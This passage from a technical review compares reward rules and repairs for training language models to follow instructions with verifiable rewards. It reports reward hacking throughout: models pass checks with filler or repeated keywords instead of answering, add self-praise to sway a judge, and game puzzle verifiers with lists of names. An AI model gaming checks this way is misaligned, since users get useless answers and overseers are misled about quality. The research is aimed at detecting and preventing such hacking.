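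This diagnosis has an implication for the reward rule that Yoon and colleagues do not spell out. With several constraints, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the response meets all of them. When code can check the constraints, this probability is 1 or 0, exactly like an all-or-nothing reward. Averaging the checks approximates it less closely. The all-or-nothing rule therefore represents the first factor better, but both rules omit the second.

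Leaving a factor out of the check need not cause harm by itself. In Mroueh's idealised analysis, if a careful summary and filler both pass, training preserves the ratio of their probabilities. A simple example suggests why real training might differ. Suppose a model answers hard prompts with a full explanation 99 percent of the time and a single word 1 percent of the time. Explanations pass the check 60 percent of the time, and single words always pass. If training only removed the failures, 98 percent of the remaining replies would still be explanations.

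To get that result, however, the policy would have to learn the constraint that determines which explanations pass. Changing how often it writes each kind of reply is easier. The average reward is 1 for a single word and 0.6 for an explanation, so updates favour single words until the policy gets better at writing explanations that pass. If it improves too slowly, it stops writing explanations before it learns to write ones that pass.

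A developer who watches only the reward would miss this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls. It also proves that even a complete record of the training run does not help detect errors that the verifier accepts. To find those errors, someone has to judge at least some responses by another standard.

### The same failure under both rules

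The five runs by Yoon and colleagues and the training by Pyatkin and colleagues used partial credit, so a model's answers can drift from the request even without an all-or-nothing rule. The two rules give the same reward on prompts with a single constraint, which made up part of the training data. But the flower problem had several constraints, and the model still ended up repeating keywords under partial credit.

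An all-or-nothing reward didn't prevent the problem either. In the IFDecorator work, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using only code checks and rewarded it only when it passed all of them. The rate at which the model took a known shortcut on their trap instructions peaked at 65.7 percent. Adding a judge's criteria, such as style and coherence, lowered the rate only slightly, and a KL penalty didn't keep it low either. One version trained without a separate check of the user's intent cheated more than the full method but scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0 percent compared with 83.7 percent.

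We can learn little from the 65.7 percent figure about how much the all-or-nothing reward contributed. Guo and colleagues designed the traps to elicit shortcuts, and they did not train a version that averaged the same checks. Averaging might have raised the rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Judges can also miss things, and partial credit does not compensate for that. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and science questions, with a reward equal to the weighted share of rubric criteria met. At intervals, they used three stronger judges to check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met.

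With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three stronger judges rejected 39 percent of the new credits in medicine at first and 65 percent by the end. In science, that share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. In a third of the false credits, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one, so a judge can reward partial compliance even within a single criterion.

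The better judge still did not make the answers better overall. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to what the rubrics left out. Yoon and colleagues saw the opposite change in length, because checks that reward the presence of content produce long answers while checks that punish forbidden words produce short ones. Chang and colleagues had seen long, repetitive responses under an all-or-nothing reward when their rubrics contained optional criteria, so padding can also occur without partial credit.

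### When honest work earns nothing

Both rules can fail, but the all-or-nothing rule may make the failure more likely on hard instructions. If a policy almost never meets all the requirements honestly, nearly all its honest attempts earn 0. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are honest failures and the other is a shortcut that wrongly passes the verifier. In standard GRPO, the shortcut gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and is the only response in the group that the update reinforces. With partial credit, good honest attempts can also score above the average. The same problem arises when two requirements conflict, because a shortcut is then the only way to pass.

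Models take shortcuts more often on hard problems in at least one area outside instruction following. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of some eastbound and westbound trains, and the model must find a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the rule sorts those trains correctly, so a model can pass by naming every eastbound train, without finding any pattern.

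To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and test the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of old names but not a rule about red cars. Some answers looked like rules but were still lists, because they referred to particular cars by name. Across all models, there were 40 such shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models trained without RLVR used none, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how the commercial models were trained.

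Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models fall back on lists when a puzzle is too hard, because the verifier may wrongly accept a list, whereas a failed attempt would earn nothing. That would be a reason to use partial credit, which gives failed attempts some reward. But the evidence is indirect, since the models were solving test puzzles, not earning rewards. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for 331 of the 458 shortcuts in the harder half. Yoon and colleagues' word-level results also show the worst losses on the hardest constraints, even though their reward gave partial credit.

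A training experiment by Helff and colleagues suggests that the verifier is to blame instead. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that differed only in whether the verifier renamed the trains before testing an answer. With the simple verifier, the reward began to diverge from true performance around step 250, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With renaming, the gap stayed near zero. Renaming removed the shortcut without making the puzzles easier or rewarding partial solutions.

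*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider disagreement about such errors. Some researchers have found that RLVR tolerates a fair amount of verifier noise and that any cheating comes from the original model. Others have found that training amplifies cheating. The train experiment supports the second view, at least for a flaw that a policy can learn to exploit with the same trick every time, which it can't do with random errors.

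### Praise aimed at the judge

Another shortcut is to influence the judge instead of doing the task better. In early experiments with RIFL's all-or-nothing reward, He and colleagues saw self-praise such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and lists this kind of self-praise among the biases, along with a preference for long answers. Training can therefore raise the score by increasing the bias term alone.

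The combination rule affects how much reward a model gains by bluffing the judge. Suppose a hiking guide written by the model misses one of seven criteria, and adding self-praise turns the judge's "no" into a "yes" 30 percent of the time. The praise adds 0.04 to the expected reward under an average and 0.30 under an all-or-nothing rule. If the guide misses three criteria and the praise affects each verdict independently, the average gives the larger gain, 0.13 compared with 0.03. But praise that sways the judge's opinion of the whole response could flip all three verdicts together, which would bring the all-or-nothing gain back to 0.30. When the effects are independent, the all-or-nothing rule therefore rewards self-praise most for near misses, which become more common as a model improves.

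He and colleagues found that their trained judge was less susceptible to self-praise than an off-the-shelf one. Adding a criterion against self-evaluation also helped, and when they removed it and another against cut-off endings, the artifacts returned. They describe these results without measuring how often the behaviour occurred. They also do not say whether it appeared in their partial-credit runs, so their observation shows that an all-or-nothing reward permits self-praise, but not that it encourages self-praise more than partial credit does.

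### A veto for every listed requirement

The argument for the all-or-nothing rule is that a response earns nothing if it fails any listed requirement. Under an average, a response that skips one requirement out of five still earns 0.8 and may score higher than an honest attempt at all five. This difference matters a great deal when the skipped requirement is the request itself.

A small calculation shows how far this protection extends by comparing an honest answer with filler under four constraints. The filler ignores the request but always meets the constraints. The honest answer always addresses the request and has a certain chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others. In the first three rows, a judge checks the request as a fifth item on the list and wrongly accepts filler 5 percent of the time. In the last three, nothing checks the request.

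| Is the request on the list? | Chance of meeting each constraint | Average: honest / filler | All-or-nothing: honest / filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.05 |
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| No | 0.9 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 1.00 |
| No | 0.7 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.00 |
| No | 0.4 | 0.40 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 |

When the request is on the list, the average favours filler once the honest answer's chance of meeting each constraint drops below about 0.76. The all-or-nothing reward favours the honest answer until that chance drops below about 0.47. Below that, filler earns more because the judge occasionally passes it by mistake, as the argument about hard instructions predicts.

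Without a check on the request, filler scores higher than a real answer under both rules, and its lead is larger under the all-or-nothing reward. At a chance of 0.7, the lead is 0.76, compared with 0.30 under the average. Versions of GRPO that divide by the spread of rewards would reduce this difference, but its direction is clear enough. A strict rule protects the requirements that are checked but can add to the pressure to neglect any that aren't. The last three rows resemble IF-RLVR, where code checked only the constraints. Filler's lead also grows under the average as the constraints get harder, which is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' finding that the hardest constraints did the most damage.

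### The nearest thing to a direct test

No study here trains the same model once with an all-or-nothing reward and once with an average, using identical verdicts, and then measures shortcuts or answer quality. He and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and *Rubrics to Tokens* changed the reward rule, but they scored the resulting models on listed requirements.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It reports training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The trained model scored higher on each question's own rubric but much lower on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that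 the referral should not be buried in text.

The paper's explanation is that easy criteria can make up for hard ones. A reminder to drink water takes no medical judgement, but it may score as many points as the correct decision about whether to go to hospital. The paper then changes how the judge handles the criteria. In one version, the judge receives the original criteria in groups, and a group's combined weight counts only if all its criteria hold. In the next, the judge gives one score for the whole list. The last three rows use rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

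| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Score on the question's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

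Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Halving the maximum response length recovered only 1.1 points, so shorter answers alone don't explain the benefit of grouping. This is the best available evidence that adding up separate criteria encourages a model to neglect important ones.

These results are much weaker evidence for strict conjunction. Graded credit within each group of criteria did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and a single overall score did slightly better than the original criteria in all-or-nothing groups, so the paper does not claim that a hard AND is better. In all the improved versions, no criterion earns credit on its own. The judge also read different text and returned fewer verdicts in each version, so the formula was not the only change. The criteria groups' scores were still added together in every row except the last.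 In that row, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses, which is a common problem with very strict rules.

A test on the untrained model's answers helps explain why the gain was limited. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but barely changed the grouped reward, so grouping removed the reward for padding. Deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points and the grouped reward by 0.8, although a veto should have made the grouped reward fall sharply. Presumably most groups had already failed on some other criterion, so the deletion could not lower their score any further.

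Every trained version in the table also scored far below the original model on the physicians' criteria. In science, where the criteria require actual derivations, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Training still did not protect qualities missing from the rubrics, such as leaving out needless material.

A direct test could repeat Yoon and colleagues' experiment with one small change, multiplying the constraint checks instead of averaging them, and compare the quality of the answers. Running it both with and without a check on the request would also test the calculation above. If that calculation is right, the all-or-nothing reward should produce better answers than the averaged reward when the request is checked, and worse answers when it is not.

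## Which changes to the reward keep the request in view?

In many of the training runs where answer quality fell, nothing in the reward measured whether a response answered the request. Several groups have tried to fix this by adding a term to the reward, keeping the policy closer to the original model, or making the checks more accurate. These fixes usually reduce the gain in constraint satisfaction. A new term also gives the policy something new to exploit, so the best evidence that a fix works comes from measures not used in training.

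### A bonus for good answers

Pyatkin and colleagues combined their constraint checks with a general reward model of the kind developed for RLHF. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score for the response, the final reward F is:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score, so the bonus goes to answers it rates above average. Suppose a prompt has five constraints worth one point each. Filler that meets all five earns 4.5 if the reward model rates it poorly. A proper answer that is rated well earns 5 if it meets four constraints and 4 if it meets three. The difference between a good rating and a poor one is therefore worth as much as one and a half constraints.

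| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks plus preference bonus | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The bonus restored 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but about three quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared. Some of the drop on IFBench may be due to less training, since the scores with the bonus come from step 1,100 of a run with 8 rollouts per prompt, while the usual set-up had 16. The reward model may also give lower scores to text that looks odd only because it obeys a constraint.

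A policy can learn to write whatever a reward model overrates. The threshold limits the incentive to do this, because raising a score that already passes, such as from 8 to 20, adds no reward. AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge, so the recovery there probably doesn't come only from exploiting one reward model's errors.

Pyatkin and colleagues used the bonus with partial credit, where V is above zero if a response meets at least one constraint. With an all-or-nothing V, the proper answer that meets four of five constraints would earn 0, while the poorly rated filler would earn 0.5. The bonus would then distinguish only between responses that pass every check.

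### A veto for missing the point

In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues made answering the request a requirement instead of a bonus. A judge model infers what the user wanted and checks whether the response delivers it. The judge's prompt covers missing components, gaps in reasoning, contradictions and safety, and includes an instruction to fail the response for any single fault. A response passes overall only if it passes this check, called IntentCheck, as well as the code checks and all the judge's other criteria.

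The veto is for replies that meet a prompt's constraints without doing the task. For example, one training task was to classify a review of a closed restaurant as positive or negative. The answer had to be in capitals, with at least two phrases in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". A model trained without IntentCheck replied "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY", which meets all three constraints but doesn't classify the review.

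Guo and colleagues credit IntentCheck with reducing the hack rate, the share of trap instructions on which a model takes a known shortcut, from 14.53 to 7.60 percent. But those figures compare Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before and after training with the full IFDecorator method, which also includes the difficulty filter. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has published scores both with and without IntentCheck.

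| Model | Training | Hack rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 25.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without IntentCheck | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 5.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Full method | 7.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full method | 10.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 31.4% | 83.2% |
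| Qwen3-8B | Full method | 17.2% | 85.4% |

The check removed about four fifths of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's shortcuts and lowered its IFEval score by 6.3 points. That drop is hard to interpret because some of the 90.0 percent probably came from replies like the one about the restaurant, which are of no value to a user. The Llama model's hack rate hardly changed, so how much the check helps depends a good deal on the model.

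IntentCheck also takes computing power. For the smaller models, Guo and colleagues ran the judges on eight graphics processors, in addition to the eight used for training. A 7-billion-parameter judge prevented nearly as many shortcuts as the 32-billion-parameter one. But the trained model's average over 12 tests of general ability fell from 66.95 to 64.70 when the small judge did all the judging, and rose slightly to 67.18 with the large judge.

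A policy might learn to fool the intent judge. The trip wires would catch some attempts, but they cover only four known patterns, so they would miss a fluent answer that only seems to serve the user's purpose. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 18.32 to 30.72. The same Qwen model judged both the training and this test, so an independent rating would be more convincing.

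### Two more questions on the rubric

RIFL's rubrics already cover the request, but some responses flattered the judge, so He et al. added two questions to every rubric. One asks whether the response is free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluation. The other asks whether the response is complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

He and colleagues report that the questions fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't give rates or the effect on benchmark scores. Under an all-or-nothing reward, extra criteria also make an imperfect judge more likely to fail a flawless response. If the judge recognises a met criterion 95 percent of the time, going from seven criteria to nine lowers that response's chance of passing from 70 to 63 percent.

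The questions also cover only the tricks that He and colleagues had already seen, so a policy that found a subtler way to influence the judge would still pass both. A judge can probably recognise open self-praise more easily than it can resist its influence, which would explain why asking directly works.

### Why rewarding likelihood leads to repetition

Yoon and colleagues looked for a repair that needs no judge. Constraint checks ignore how expected a response is given the request alone, which they had measured with ℓ, the average log-probability per token under the original model. The obvious repair is to reward ℓ directly. With r as the share of constraints met, they tried this reward for every response with r above zero:

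r + 0.1 × exp(ℓ)

The exponential turns ℓ into a number between 0 and 1, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.1. On Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, the bonus raised the average log-probability as intended, from −1.50 before training to −0.68 after. But response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10, which is lower than with no bonus.

The trained model had learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Repetition increases the bonus because predictable repeats raise the average score per token. Suppose a 100-token answer scores −1.5 per token and the policy adds 300 tokens of repetition that score −0.1 each. The average rises to −0.45, and the bonus nearly triples, from 0.022 to 0.064, although the answer is no better.

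### A floor and a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, rewards a response for having a likelihood within a certain range rather than for being as likely as possible. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. A frozen copy of the model then scores both answers given only the request.

The answer written with the constraints sets the floor, ℓ₀. A response below it may be answering the request less well than the model did before training. The answer written without them sets the ceiling, ℓ₁. Yoon and colleagues assume that the original model already answers plain requests well, so a response has no good reason to be more predictable than that. The reward has three cases:

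r, if ℓ < ℓ₀

r + 0.1 (provided r > 0), if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁

0, if ℓ > ℓ₁

If the floor happens to lie above the ceiling, there is no bonus, and responses above the ceiling still earn 0.

The table applies the rule to the summary of the causes of the First World War, with an invented floor of −1.5 and ceiling of −0.6.

| Response | Constraints met | ℓ | Checks alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper summary | 3 of 3 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
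| Proper summary, one paragraph too long | 2 of 3 | −1.0 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Unrelated filler | 3 of 3 | −5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One phrase repeated | 3 of 3 | −0.2 | 1.00 | 0 |

Removing either bound brings back a failure. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
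| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the floor, filler gets the same bonus as a proper answer, and the policy ended up writing even shorter and less predictable responses than with the checks alone. Without the ceiling, responses grew longer and more predictable, and their quality fell. The damage was smaller than with the direct bonus, presumably because a response gains nothing more once it is above the floor.

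A single random answer sets each bound, which could make the range unreliable. Yoon and colleagues tested this by sampling eight answers of each kind and calculating a 95 percent confidence interval for each average. They then trained one model with a narrower range and another with a wider one. The models scored 4.04 and 4.00 on quality, and 28.67 and 30.67 on constraint satisfaction, respectively, so the exact bounds seem to matter little.

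### What CALIF gained and gave up

Averaged over the five settings, CALIF kept 43 percent of the gain in constraint satisfaction, with no loss of quality.

| Average of five settings | Before training | Checks alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality, passed before and after | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |
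| Change in quality, failed before and passed after | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also compared 1,500 pairs of responses to the same prompts. It preferred the CALIF model's response in 1,065 pairs and the response from the model trained on checks alone in 222. The CALIF model answered the Python question with a three-sentence explanation, where the model trained on checks alone had answered only "config". The explanation was rated 7, the same as the original model's response.

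Quality held up at every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. This may seem odd, because in the invented example, with a bonus of 0.1, filler that meets all three constraints still scores higher than a proper summary that meets two. A plausible explanation is that standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight rollouts pass every check, the checks alone give no signal. If four of them also earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. The bonus would then determine the update whenever the checks produce a tie.

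If that is right, CALIF might also suit an all-or-nothing reward, under which many responses that pass in full tie. Yoon and colleagues tested it only with partial credit. On hard instructions, filler might be the only response that passes, so a bonus for natural answers would have no passing natural answer to reward.

The floor may explain some of the lost compliance. If the original model ignores an unusual constraint, such as writing in capitals, the floor stays high, and a response that follows it can miss the bonus just for looking unusual. The floor is lower when the original model tries to follow the constraint, because its own attempt is also unexpected.

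Because ℓ is an average, a policy could exploit CALIF's range by mixing strange text with repetition so that ℓ lands between the bounds. In the example, equal amounts of text at −2.4 and −0.1 average −1.25. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in the small Qwen model. Its share of distinct two-token sequences was 0.698, close to the original 0.713, and ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not used in training, did not fall.

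### Likelihood or a judge?

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge. A response earned the same bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint and the judge scored it above the judge's average score on the training data. They tried two judges, the original model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: satisfaction | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
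|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood range (CALIF) | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Original model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF had the highest constraint satisfaction for both models, while training with the larger judge produced the best-rated answers. The ratings somewhat favour training with a judge, because the judges scored the training responses using the same instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to rate the answers. The differences in quality are modest.

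The difference in compute and memory is clearer. A judge must generate a score for every rollout, and the larger judge also needs memory for 30 billion parameters. CALIF needs at most one extra pass through a model that training with a KL penalty already keeps in memory. A judge might be the better choice when the original model answers plain requests badly, since CALIF uses those answers as its standard.

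### Holding the policy back

A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the original model, did not replace these additions in tests by Yoon and colleagues. It preserved answer quality but also stopped the policy from learning the constraints. They tried seven strengths, from 0 to 0.05, on the small Qwen model. The strongest kept quality at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF reached 28.78 at about the same quality.

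Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a penalty strength of 0.005. Without IntentCheck, the hack rate stayed high despite the penalty. In the full method, the penalty lowered the IFEval score from 83.73 to 82.62 and the average general ability score from 67.18 to 65.88.

The KL penalty discourages obeying constraints as well as adding filler. It compares the policy with the original model on the whole prompt, including the constraints, and the original model often breaks them, so learning to obey them counts as a departure. CALIF measures only how well a response fits the request, and it still worked when Yoon and colleagues removed the KL penalty. However, the penalty has the advantage of not relying on a judge whose scores the policy could learn to inflate.

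### More accurate checks

A developer can drop the checks that make the most mistakes instead of adding a judgement about the answer. Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested this with an all-or-nothing reward in *Precision over Diversity* (2026). Of their 22,000 instructions, 22.3 percent had hard constraints, which code checked, and the rest had soft constraints, which the judge model Qwen3-32B checked. They trained each of four models separately on the hard part, the soft part and the whole set. The scores are averages over five benchmarks and count only responses that meet every constraint.

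| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, training on hard constraints alone did about as well overall as mixed training, with less than a quarter of the data and no judge. It also beat training on soft constraints alone on all four models. The paper says that training on hard constraints consistently beats mixed training, but each approach has the higher average on two models. On CFBench, which includes soft constraints, mixed training did as well or better on every model.

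The judge's errors are a likely reason. Measured against human experts' judgments, Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9 percent of the responses that failed on soft constraints when it judged all the constraints at once, and 54.7 percent when it judged them one at a time. Code caught 81.2 percent of the failures on hard constraints.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by training on hard constraints and setting the reward to 1 at random, regardless of the checks' results. Doing this for up to 10 percent of responses caused no harm, but higher rates lowered the scores. A judge that makes the same exploitable mistake every time could do more damage at the same error rate.

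Zeng and colleagues then cleaned up the mixed data. They removed every instruction that never earned a reward in a short pilot run (for example, five epochs), and they allowed at most one soft constraint per instruction. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.79, up from 57.26 with ordinary mixed training, and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.55, up from 65.03. For the larger model, a training step took 8.23 minutes instead of 19.63.

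These gains in compliance are impressive, but they are weak evidence that the replies fulfilled the request. The reply that repeated five keywords instead of solving the flower problem passed accurate code checks. More precise checks remove false passes on the listed requirements, but they cannot add a missing requirement. If anything, relying more on code narrows the list to the kind of constraint that caused the harm in IF-RLVR.

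The evidence on answer quality is thin. Scores on WritingBench, a test of writing ability, rose from 5.9 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 6.1 to 6.4 for the larger, but there are no figures for hard-only or ordinary mixed training. Zeng and colleagues also found that training on hard constraints shifted the model's attention, its internal weighting of the prompt, from the constraints towards the request. They take this as a sign that the model has absorbed the skill of following instructions, but more attention to the request does not necessarily mean a better answer.

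One of their comparisons is misleading. They contrast their model's stable GSM8K maths score of 92.3 with a 76.8-point fall for IF-RLVR. Pyatkin and colleagues trained that IF-RLVR model from a base model with no earlier post-training, so its score of 15.3 doesn't show how much the constraint rewards reduced its maths ability.

### The trade-offs side by side

Each group of three figures in the table gives the result before training, after training without the repair, and after training with it. The figures come from different models, benchmarks and amounts of training, so they cannot be used to rank the repairs. A lower hack rate is better.

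| Repair | Model | Compliance | Answering the request | What a policy might exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-model bonus | Tülu 3 8B | IFBench: 25.5, 44.6, 30.0 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5, 21.3, 31.6 | Text that the reward model overrates |
| IntentCheck | Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval: 72.6, 90.0, 83.7 | Hack rate: 25.6%, 27.6%, 5.5% | Answers that only look useful to the judge |
| Two extra rubric questions | Llama 4 Maverick | No separate figures | Fewer artifacts, no rates given | Tricks that the questions don't mention |
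| CALIF | Average of five settings | IFBench: 27.0, 44.9, 34.6 | Quality: 4.51, 2.96, 4.59 | Text that averages out between the bounds |
| Strong KL penalty | Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench: 22.2, 41.4, 23.0 | Quality: 3.98, 2.16, 3.98 | Nothing obvious, but it blocks useful learning too |
| Cleaned-up mixed data | Qwen2.5-7B | Five benchmarks: 51.6, 57.3, 64.8 | WritingBench: 5.9, no figure, 6.0 | Anything the checks leave out |

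## What carries over beyond the training tasks?

A developer can train a model on a few dozen kinds of constraint, but users will ask for others. The training is worthwhile only if the model also gets better at following instructions it has never practised. Unwanted habits learned in training, such as guessing, cheating or trying to please a grader, may also carry over.

The experiments on new instructions test instruction following directly, although most of their rewards gave some partial credit. The evidence on other behaviour comes from studies of pass-or-fail rewards, mostly for maths, code and factual questions, and none of them examines instructions with several constraints separately.

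### Unfamiliar constraints

IF-RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score on IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6 percent, although none of IFBench's 58 constraints appeared in its training. The gain varied a lot between types of constraint.

| Type of IFBench constraint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
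| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |

Pyatkin and colleagues designed their 29 training constraints to teach basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting. The test constraints are new, but many of them require skills the model has practised. The trained model still failed more than half of IFBench, but scored 92.2 percent on IFEval, whose constraints were part of its training.

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Perhaps practice on prompts with many constraints makes prompts with fewer constraints easier. However, the reward was a weighted sum, so a policy could learn from a prompt long before it met every constraint. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the same prompts would earn a reward less often, and the benefit might shrink or disappear for a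 weak model.

The numbers inside the constraints also matter. In one experiment, a constraint such as "at most N sentences" used values of N from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Policies trained on a different range from the test consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. The policies had apparently learned something about typical lengths as well as the general rule.

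Training on one kind of constraint only partly makes up for leaving out another. Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most, while leaving out letter case or format constraints had little effect. This may be partly because the model had less left to learn about some constraints than others, since the original model already met 94.2 percent of the format constraints but only 68.6 percent of the length constraints. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to the training set improved IFEval scores but had little effect on IFBench scores.

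Unlike these experiments, *Rubrics to Tokens* compared different rules for combining checks. All three models scored slightly higher on IFBench when trained with the all-or-nothing reward than with partial credit. Transfer to new constraints therefore doesn't seem to require partial credit, at least for models that already succeed fairly often.

### Rewards or example pairs?

The verifiers can also produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model from fixed pairs of a better and a worse response. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts. Five other models wrote the responses, which were paired so that the better one met every constraint and the worse one missed at least one.

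| Starting model | Test | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised training | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised training and an earlier round of DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised training | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised training and an earlier round of DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

Most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar constraints. It led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, where 1.3 points is about four prompts.

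The pairs came disproportionately from easy prompts. Of the prompts that the five models answered with every constraint met, 54 percent had one constraint and only 2 percent had five. GRPO doesn't need a fully successful response, because it can learn from any prompt whose responses get different rewards. It would lose some of this advantage with an all-or-nothing reward, since the hardest prompts would again produce no successes and their responses would all get the same reward.

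### Starting points and conversations

Models usually learn to chat before reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, which had only learned to predict text, and let them reason before answering. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base model scored 53.7 on IFBench after training and the chat model scored 45.9. For OLMo 2, the scores were 46.6 and 44.6. The base models could write up to 10,240 tokens and the chat models only 2,048, so the reasoning may explain the difference better than the starting point does. Although the Qwen model trained from a base model followed new constraints well, it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests ordinary requests.

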